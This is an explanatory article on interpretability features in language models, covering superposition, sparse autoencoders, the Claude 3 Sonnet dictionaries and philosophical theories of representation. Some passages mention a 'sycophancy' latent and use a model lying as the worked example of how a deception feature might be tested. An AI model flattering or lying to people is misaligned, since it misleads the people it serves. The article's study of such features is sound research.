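# What a learned feature in a neural network can correspond to: concepts, behaviours, propositions, attitudes, or nothing represented at all

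## What is a feature, and what kinds of thing might it correspond to?

In neural network research, a feature is a unit of a network's internal activity that someone has picked out for study. Features are the basic units of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. Most features have a short label, which a researcher or another language model wrote after looking at when the unit is active. The label alone doesn't establish what the feature corresponds to, and labels name different sorts of thing. Some name objects, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", or behaviours, such as "sycophancy" (telling people what they want to hear). Others name claims that could be true or false, or states such as uncertainty. Researchers have been unable to label some features.

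### Tokens, activations and directions

Most of this research concerns large language models, which read and write text in small pieces. A piece is a token: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Nearly all current models are transformers, which means that they pass each token through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions:

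$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector arriving at layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the vector at each token position separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

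An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one point while processing one input. An activation of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. An activation of 5,000 numbers is an arrow in a space of 5,000 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the same arithmetic applies. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space. We measure how far an activation points along a direction of length 1 by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products.

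One reason to expect directions to mean something is a famous result about the vectors that language systems use for words, cited in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases and holds that networks encode things as directions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

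### Why single neurons are hard to read

The neuron seems the obvious unit to study. A neuron is a single number in an activation, at a place where the architecture handles the numbers one by one, such as inside an MLP block, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. The architecture doesn't treat the numbers in the residual stream individually, so one could scramble the coordinates there and undo the scrambling in the weights that follow without changing the model's behaviour.

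Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as curves in an image, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

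The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes while training determines the feature directions, so a single axis can partly align with several of them.

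Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five made-up input quantities into two numbers and recover all five. When all the quantities were always present, the network stored the two most important as arrows at right angles and dropped the rest. When each quantity was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Storing more than two quantities causes interference. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a quantity present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. Subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero removes noise of that size, and the noise seldom accumulates as long as few quantities are present together.

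Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Under either explanation, individual neurons are the wrong place to look for units with a single meaning, so interpretability researchers turned to directions in activation space.

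### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes in an activation from the model under study and tries to reproduce it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock, the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their encoder computes how much of each direction to use:

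$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation after rescaling, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the output of unit $i$ in the autoencoder's hidden layer. Such a unit is a latent. The weights $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the offset $b^{\mathrm{enc}}$ come out of training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then adds up the directions:

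$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

$F$ is the size of the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that goes with latent $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset that also comes out of training, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues call the latents "features". Strictly, a latent belongs to the autoencoder, and only its direction lies in the activation space of the language model. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

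$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty. It adds up the strengths of the active latents, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and $\lambda$ sets how much the total counts. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the latents any sparser. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count stays flat under small changes to the weights, so gradient descent can't use it.

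The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions offers many ways to write the same activation. Take the activation (2.6, 0.8) and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two of the possible pairs give the activation exactly:

$$(2.6,\ 0.8) = 2\times(1,\ 0) + 1\times(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

$$(2.6,\ 0.8) = 2.6\times(1,\ 0) + 0.8\times(0,\ 1)$$

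Both versions use two latents and have no reconstruction error. The penalty favours the version with (0.6, 0.8) because its strengths sum to 3.0, while those in the version with (0, 1) sum to 3.4. The remaining pair, (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.8), would need a negative strength, which ReLU rules out.

Suppose that (1, 0) is the direction for bridges and (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for fog. We would then interpret the activation (2.6, 0.8) as "bridge, with some fog". The first coordinate is 2.6, of which 2 comes from the bridge and 0.6 from the fog, so it is a small example of polysemanticity. The interpretation also depends on which directions the dictionary contains. If we add a fourth direction that points straight at (2.6, 0.8), the dictionary can represent the activation with one latent of strength 2.72 instead of two whose strengths total 3. This is one reason why people dispute whether a dictionary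 finds the network's own units.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents still in use (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
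| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that ever activate. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which for the largest dictionary is less than a thousandth of one per cent. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so a list of active latents omits whatever the model was doing in the remaining variance, which was up to 35%.

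Both the model and the method are now dated. The L1 penalty is known to cause shrinkage, which means it lowers the strength even of latents that belong in the sum. For one latent whose correct strength is 2, the loss at strength $a$ is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$, or 1.9 when $\lambda = 0.2$. Several later designs try to avoid this. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is on and how strongly, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and top-k SAEs keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the others to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the standard L1 version mainly as a baseline. The Sonnet dictionaries still matter here because the philosophical argument about kinds of feature started from their labels.

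### Vehicle and content

In this literature, "feature" sometimes means something inside a network and sometimes something in the world. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples of both uses from two of the field's founding papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but in the same paper they wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of an image, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also count curve detectors, which are neurons, as features.

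Williams borrows the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For a vision model, one research question is whether it represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. Another is which part of the network does the representing, such as a single neuron or a direction, and in which layer. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate vehicles but does not establish what they represent. Philosophers have several competing theories of what fixes a vehicle's content.

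*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a vehicle more strictly, as something whose *function* is to encode a content. A unit that merely happens to correlate with bridges would not qualify. The paper also adds propositions, which can be true or false, to the objects, properties, categories and relations that the 2024 post listed as possible contents. Features could therefore represent quite different kinds of content.

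Researchers also use "feature" for different kinds of internal object. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four: individual neurons, linear directions, the elements of an SAE's dictionary, and the components of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation). The paper notes that all four are things a researcher can intervene on. Two papers that both report "a feature for refusal" may therefore be describing different kinds of object, regardless of what those objects represent.

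### Does a feature have to be something people understand?

Many definitions require a feature to be interpretable by humans. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues also tie a feature to a human-interpretable concept, but they further require that the feature's activity predict the concept and that changing this activity affect the model's behaviour accordingly. Yet their survey defines a *concept* as any distinct, reusable unit of information, even if people couldn't describe it. Under these definitions, a network could have concepts without having features for them.

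Elhage and colleagues considered a definition of this kind but did not adopt it. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, discovered a chemical structure that matters for folding, people might not understand it at first, but it would be strange to say that the network had no feature for it. They also did not want to call every function of the input a feature, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. They loosely defined features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

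More recent work often no longer requires a feature to be understandable to humans. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature by its content, as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, so every feature must still correspond to something in the input. Joshi and colleagues define a feature simply as a subspace, a flat region such as a line or a plane through the origin of the activation space. Whether it is meaningful is then an empirical question.

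Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a usage of "feature" that leaves open whether a feature represents anything. He noticed that several labels from the Sonnet dictionaries did not name concepts in the philosopher's sense, and he suggests calling all of the interpretable units features, "where features include but are not limited to representational features". His usage is not entirely consistent, because he introduces the word for interpretable units and a few lines later allows for features that are not easily interpretable.

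Under the neutral usage, saying that a model has a feature tells us very little, because the subspace definition counts any direction as one, including "cat plus car". But a definition that requires a feature to represent a human concept settles too much in advance. Under that definition, a unit that drives flattery either represents the concept of flattery or is not a feature, whatever experiments might show. The neutral usage lets us call the unit a feature first and then use evidence to test claims about what it corresponds to.

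### Chalmers's list of kinds

The word "feature" has covered different kinds of thing from the beginning. Elhage and colleagues wanted it to include curve detectors, neurons for famous people, emotions and geographic regions, and "action" neurons that help to produce certain words. A neuron that helps to produce a word does something different from one that detects a curve. Chalmers distinguishes and names five things that a feature might correspond to.

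- A property of the system itself. Chalmers's example is the "sycophancy" latent, which he describes as active when the model is being sycophantic. A model could flatter people without having any concept of flattery, so he thinks that sycophancy looks more like a disposition to behave in a certain way, or a character trait.
- A concept, which represents an object, property, relation or category and is neither true nor false by itself. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is the standard case.
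- A proposition, which can be true or false. One latent is said to mark some code as unsafe, and "this code is unsafe" is a claim that could be mistaken.
- A propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. A latent might encode the model's own uncertainty about a claim.
- Information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret. The chemical structure in the AlphaFold example would belong here.

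He offers these as possibilities. Nearly every item comes with a "may", and he does not argue that the Sonnet dictionaries contain all five.

On a standard view that Chalmers describes, concepts combine into propositions, and attitudes are directed at propositions. The differences matter to anyone who monitors features to learn what a model is doing. An active concept shows the topic, but not what the model takes to be true about it or what, if anything, the model is trying to bring about. A property of the system is not part of this sequence, because a system can have a property without representing it, much as a person can be tall or impatient without thinking about height or patience.

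Philosophers distinguish occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A feature is a piece of activity, so it could correspond at most to an occurrent attitude, and a model might have many dispositional beliefs that no feature shows at the time. Chalmers also introduces generalised propositional attitudes, which cover a system's goals and its models of the world whether or not these count as mental states, so that people who doubt that AI systems have minds can use the vocabulary too.

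The category of useful but uninterpretable information is the least settled of the five, because it covers two cases that Chalmers does not separate. A feature might represent something people have no word for, which would still be a concept under Barez and colleagues' definition. Or a feature might be useful inside the network without representing anything, in which case "information" is probably the wrong word for what it carries.

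## How can anyone tell what a feature stands for?

Philosophers who study representation give two main kinds of answer. Some hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so they look at what makes the state occur. Others hold that content depends on what the rest of the system does with the state, so they look at its effects. Interpretability researchers similarly either read the texts on which a feature is active or change the feature and watch what the model does differently. The two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same feature.

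### Information theories and use theories

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) introduces information theories with the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. It connects these theories with probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property off a model's activations. If a probe can detect from the activations whether a cat is present, the activations carry information about cats.

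Machine learning researchers often call any state that depends statistically on something a representation of it, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability*. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The standard also gives most states too many contents. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small pieces of texture, and correlation gives no reason to choose one of these as what the cells represent.

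On a use theory, the information must also affect what the system does. Suppose a rat's brain carries detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls, but this makes no difference to anything the rat does. A use theorist has no reason to say that the brain represents the texture, although an information theorist can.

The best-known philosophical theories mix the two ideas by appealing to function. For Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander also tie content to biological function, but Neander stresses the mechanism that produces the state and Millikan the mechanisms that use it, so Millikan is closer to a use theorist. Evolution supplies the functions in animals. Language models didn't evolve, but Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point to Nicholas Shea's theory, on which learning can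 also supply functions. Training would then determine what a feature is for, though the answer may not be clear-cut, because developers train a model first to predict text and then, with different objectives, to behave as an assistant.

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should combine the two methods, because finding a component that correlates with something doesn't reveal what the component contributes. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent from their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. It was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt" for "right", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and many other programming errors. These observations are evidence of what activates the latent, but not of whether it affects the model's behaviour. To test that, they gave the model correct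 code while holding the latent at three times its highest recorded value, and the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they gave it faulty code and held the latent at a large negative value, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from both families into three criteria that researchers can test. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all of them:

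- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She offers these as building blocks that defenders of different theories can adapt, and she expects experiments to satisfy them by degrees.

Grammatical number makes a good test case because people seldom disagree about whether a noun is plural. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They found latents they describe as "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb", which lead the model to continue a prompt such as "the men in the park" with "are" instead of "is".

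**Testing for information.** Let $Z$ be the number of the subject noun, singular or plural, and let $h$ be the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the drop in uncertainty that comes from looking at $h$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before seeing the activations $h$, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(Z\mid h)$ directly, but a probe's expected prediction loss is always at least as large. Subtracting that loss from $H(Z)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about $Z$. If half of the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. For a single latent, the probe can be as simple as "guess plural if the latent is on".

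To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, a researcher removes that information, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that must continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information moves the split to 50–50, the model was using it. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has changed the tense and does not show whether the model uses number.

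When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural latents from plural subject nouns, the model produced singular verbs. Adding them to singular nouns produced plural verbs, and two larger models gave similar results. The latents for "singular" had weaker effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plural nouns and treats a noun without the mark as singular. This explains why removing the plural latents made the verb singular instead of making singular and plural verbs about equally likely. The verb still changed only in number, so the result is good evidence that the model uses these latents.

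They also found that some of the features the model uses to mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb. These features carry information about number but fail the use criterion, at least for this task. A researcher who read only the activating texts would give them the same label as the features that do affect the verb.

The hard part of the test is changing one property without changing any others. The same activation may also carry information about which word depends on which, and an intervention that disrupted that information could change the verb for that reason instead. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same. Nobody can list every other property, so this check is never complete.

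Inputs that the model gets wrong are useful for testing whether a latent misrepresents something. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the plural latent is active on "key", and switching it off changes the verb to "is", then the latent misrepresented "key" as plural. If the latent was inactive on "key", the mistake arose somewhere else.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so needn't appear in a test for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, because its test for use already checks whether a model's answers get worse as the representation becomes less accurate, which assumes that the representation can be inaccurate. Harding keeps the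 criterion because people want explanations of a model's failures as well as its successes. It is also useful for labelling features, since without a notion of error we can't tell a mistaken activation from a label that is too narrow.

### A mistake, or the wrong label?

Suppose a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge. The activation may be a mistake, or the feature may stand for bridges in general, in which case the label is wrong.

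Landau and Keren trace this puzzle to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. For example, a horse in poor light might trigger a brain state that usually occurs when a dog is present. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and it represents the horse correctly. Any apparent error can be explained away by widening the state's content like this, so a pure information theory can't account for error. On Dretske's view, a state can carry the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present, so he needs functions to allow for error. A state can have the function of indicating dogs and fail to perform it.

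Researchers face the same problem in practice. Almost all the strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' bridge feature are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but some weaker ones are on mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples makes people too confident in the name, because most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

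Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations for the weak activations. The strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or how closely the text relates to it. The autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere with each other inside the model. The label might also be slightly off. Some of these would be errors, such as interference in the model, but a graded response to related things would not. They aren't too worried about weak activations because the strong ones affect behaviour most, which amounts to judging which activations count by how the model uses them.

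A use theory also suggests an experiment in which researchers take a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge that activates the feature and look at what the model writes next. If the model puts the bridge in San Francisco, and lowering the feature's activation corrects this, the activation was a mistake. If the model with the feature lowered no longer continues the passage as one about a bridge, "bridge" is the better label. If nothing changes, the activation may be noise that later layers don't use. Sometimes the results won't favour either label. Harding allows that when researchers can't change the information about one property without changing that about another, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

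### Automated labels and their scores

Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) outlines the usual procedure. Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and collect passages where the feature is active. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description. If one passage gives the price of a Densuke watermelon and another mentions that the watermelon is Oklahoma's state vegetable, the description might be "watermelon". Another language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The label gets a higher score if these predictions are more accurate.

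Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus, another of Anthropic's models, to score a feature's label against about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. It gave a 0 if the label was irrelevant to the text and a 3 if it cleanly identified the text that had activated the feature. They did this for four features that they chose because their interpretations looked straightforward. Strong activations scored well for all four, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

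Both scores measure what information a feature carries. A high score means that the label describes the inputs well, and the score would be just as high if the model never used the feature.

### Why specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues' score measures specificity, which is how reliably the labelled thing is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the labelled thing is present. (Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. In medical statistics, "specificity" means something else.)

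Researchers measure specificity by collecting texts on which the feature is active and grading how well they match the label. To measure sensitivity, they need texts that contain the labelled thing whether or not the feature is active, and these can be rare. If one token in 100,000 refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, finding 1,000 such tokens in ordinary text means searching about 100 million. A language model could write the texts instead, but they may not be typical of the topic. A label that is too broad can also make a feature seem insensitive. For example, a feature that responds only to suspension bridges will be inactive on texts about other bridges, so it will seem insensitive if it is labelled "bridges". For these reasons, Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of sensitivity.

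Tian and colleagues measured each feature's sensitivity without using labels. They collected 15 passages that activated the feature, asked a language model to write 10 similar ones, and calculated the share of new passages that also activated it. They first applied this method to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. To check whether flaws in the new passages explained this, human raters compared them with the originals, without knowing which new passages had activated the feature. They judged 79% of the passages that had not activated it to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had.

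Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although the share they found was only 6%. The true share could be higher, because they excluded 79% of the 10,000 latents they sampled, which probably left the simpler features. The excluded latents were either too rarely active or not reliably active on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionary grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of poor sensitivity is that a specific latent can be active in place of a general one. A "maths" latent may be inactive on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" latent is active there, and using one latent instead of two reduces the autoencoder's sparsity loss. The label "maths" would then be correct for almost every activation, but the latent's inactivity would be poor evidence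 that a text contains no maths.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked whether the features that respond to a word are also the ones that make the model produce it. They first used a method called the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, where a vector is turned into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies it directly to a feature's direction. They kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores, which are the ones the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output.

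A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly which are also on this list. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), raised the feature a great deal, and computed

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is that token's rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The output score is the increase in $P$ that the intervention causes. It is close to 1 when the intervention makes a listed token almost certain to come next.

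In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (6,800 in all), features in the first half of the layers usually had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third of the layers, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no useful effect on the sentence "She saw a…". At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of forms of "hair". With the right amount of steering, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Someone labelling this feature from its strongest inputs would probably not have written "hair".

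The output score also helped to pick features for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular, because features that promote those tokens already get higher output scores. They also used AxBench, a public benchmark in which a language model rates whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the published results for sparse autoencoders, though their own rerun without any selection had already beaten those results. Relative to the rerun, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor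 Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the general point, finding across several tasks and steering methods that picking the features that correlate best with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it.

The distinction between input and output features probably doesn't apply to all features, because both scores depend on individual tokens. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Some of them may carry out intermediate steps in the computation, and others may respond to ideas that no short list of tokens captures. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries came from the middle of the model, and their code-error latent both responded to errors and caused the model to produce them.

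### Describing features by their effects

If the inputs that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects, a label could be based on the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three kinds of evidence to give the language model that writes the label: the passages that activate the feature most, the tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature's direction, and the tokens whose scores change most when someone raises the feature's activation. They tested the labels on thousands of autoencoder latents and neurons from four models.

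They tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that, according to the label, should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. This test is easy to pass, so "famous cities" might pass as a label for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. For the output test, they generated three sets of texts by steering the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, and it would be right a third of the time by guessing.

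Labels based on activating passages did better on the input test, while labels based on a feature's effects did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three kinds of evidence did best overall, but the judge still picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream and 45–50% for features of the MLP layers.

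Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of labels for 100 latents, one label from activating passages and one from the logit lens, choosing cases in which both labels had passed both tests. They sorted the pairs by hand:

| How the two labels compare | Share |
|---|---|
| They describe much the same thing | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The label from effects is more general | 23% |
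| They have no clear connection | 13% |

In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and raising its activation makes the model write about war. Labelling the feature from either observation alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that it promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Labels based on a latent's effects can also help with latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had never been active in a public database and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promotes. They activated 62% of those from the residual stream and 9% of those from the MLP layers. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Whether a latent seems dead therefore depends partly on which texts someone has tried, but a response to such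 an artificial prompt is weak evidence that the latent represents anything.

### What each kind of feature would look like

A label such as "deception" could fit several kinds of feature. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The feature could also stand for an attitude, such as a belief or a goal, and one would then have to find out which. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

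The table lists what researchers would expect to observe in each case, using lying as the example. A feature could fit more than one row. For instance, a feature that represents the concept of a lie might also make the model more likely to lie.

| If the feature were… | It would be active… | Raising it would… | Removing it would… |
|---|---|---|---|
| a detector of lies | on passages that contain lies, perhaps only in certain wordings | have little effect, or garble the text | change nothing |
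| the concept of a lie | on mentions of lying in any wording or language, including "she didn't lie" | make the model bring up lying, whatever the subject | make the model worse at tasks that need the idea, such as explaining why a character lied |
| a cause of lying | when the model itself is about to lie, on any subject, but not when it reads about liars | make the model give false answers to questions it can answer correctly | make the model lie less, while it can still discuss lies |
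| an attitude, such as the belief that a certain speaker is lying | when the model treats that speaker as a liar, rightly or wrongly, but not when a text merely mentions the possibility | make the model stop relying on what the speaker says, across many different questions | make the model rely on the speaker again |

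## When does a feature stand for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge?

A feature that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge should be active whether a text names the bridge or describes an orange bridge in San Francisco, and whether the text is in English or Korean. The rest of the network should also use the feature's activity in ways related to the bridge, whichever wording activated it.

Researchers found units of this kind before they had sparse autoencoders. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described single neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. Some responded to one famous person and others to one region of the world, in both photographs and written words. Most neurons are harder to interpret than these. The best-known concept feature found since then is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

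### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Sonnet. It activates most strongly on the bridge's name in English text. It also activates on images of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Sonnet accepts images, and its middle layer seems to use much the same direction for a picture of the bridge as for a sentence about it.

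As a basic check of sensitivity, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. Some sentences spell out the sound of the English name and others translate its meaning, so the feature can't be detecting a specific string of letters. The test is easy, though, because the opening sentence names the bridge and says where it is.

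The feature's weak activations, on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, are harder to interpret because the Golden Gate Bridge is an individual, so Alcatraz can't be an atypical example of it. If the feature stood for a category, we might expect weak activations, because people treat categories as graded. For instance, they judge a penguin to be an atypical bird. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) concludes that the concepts language models form are partly graded too.

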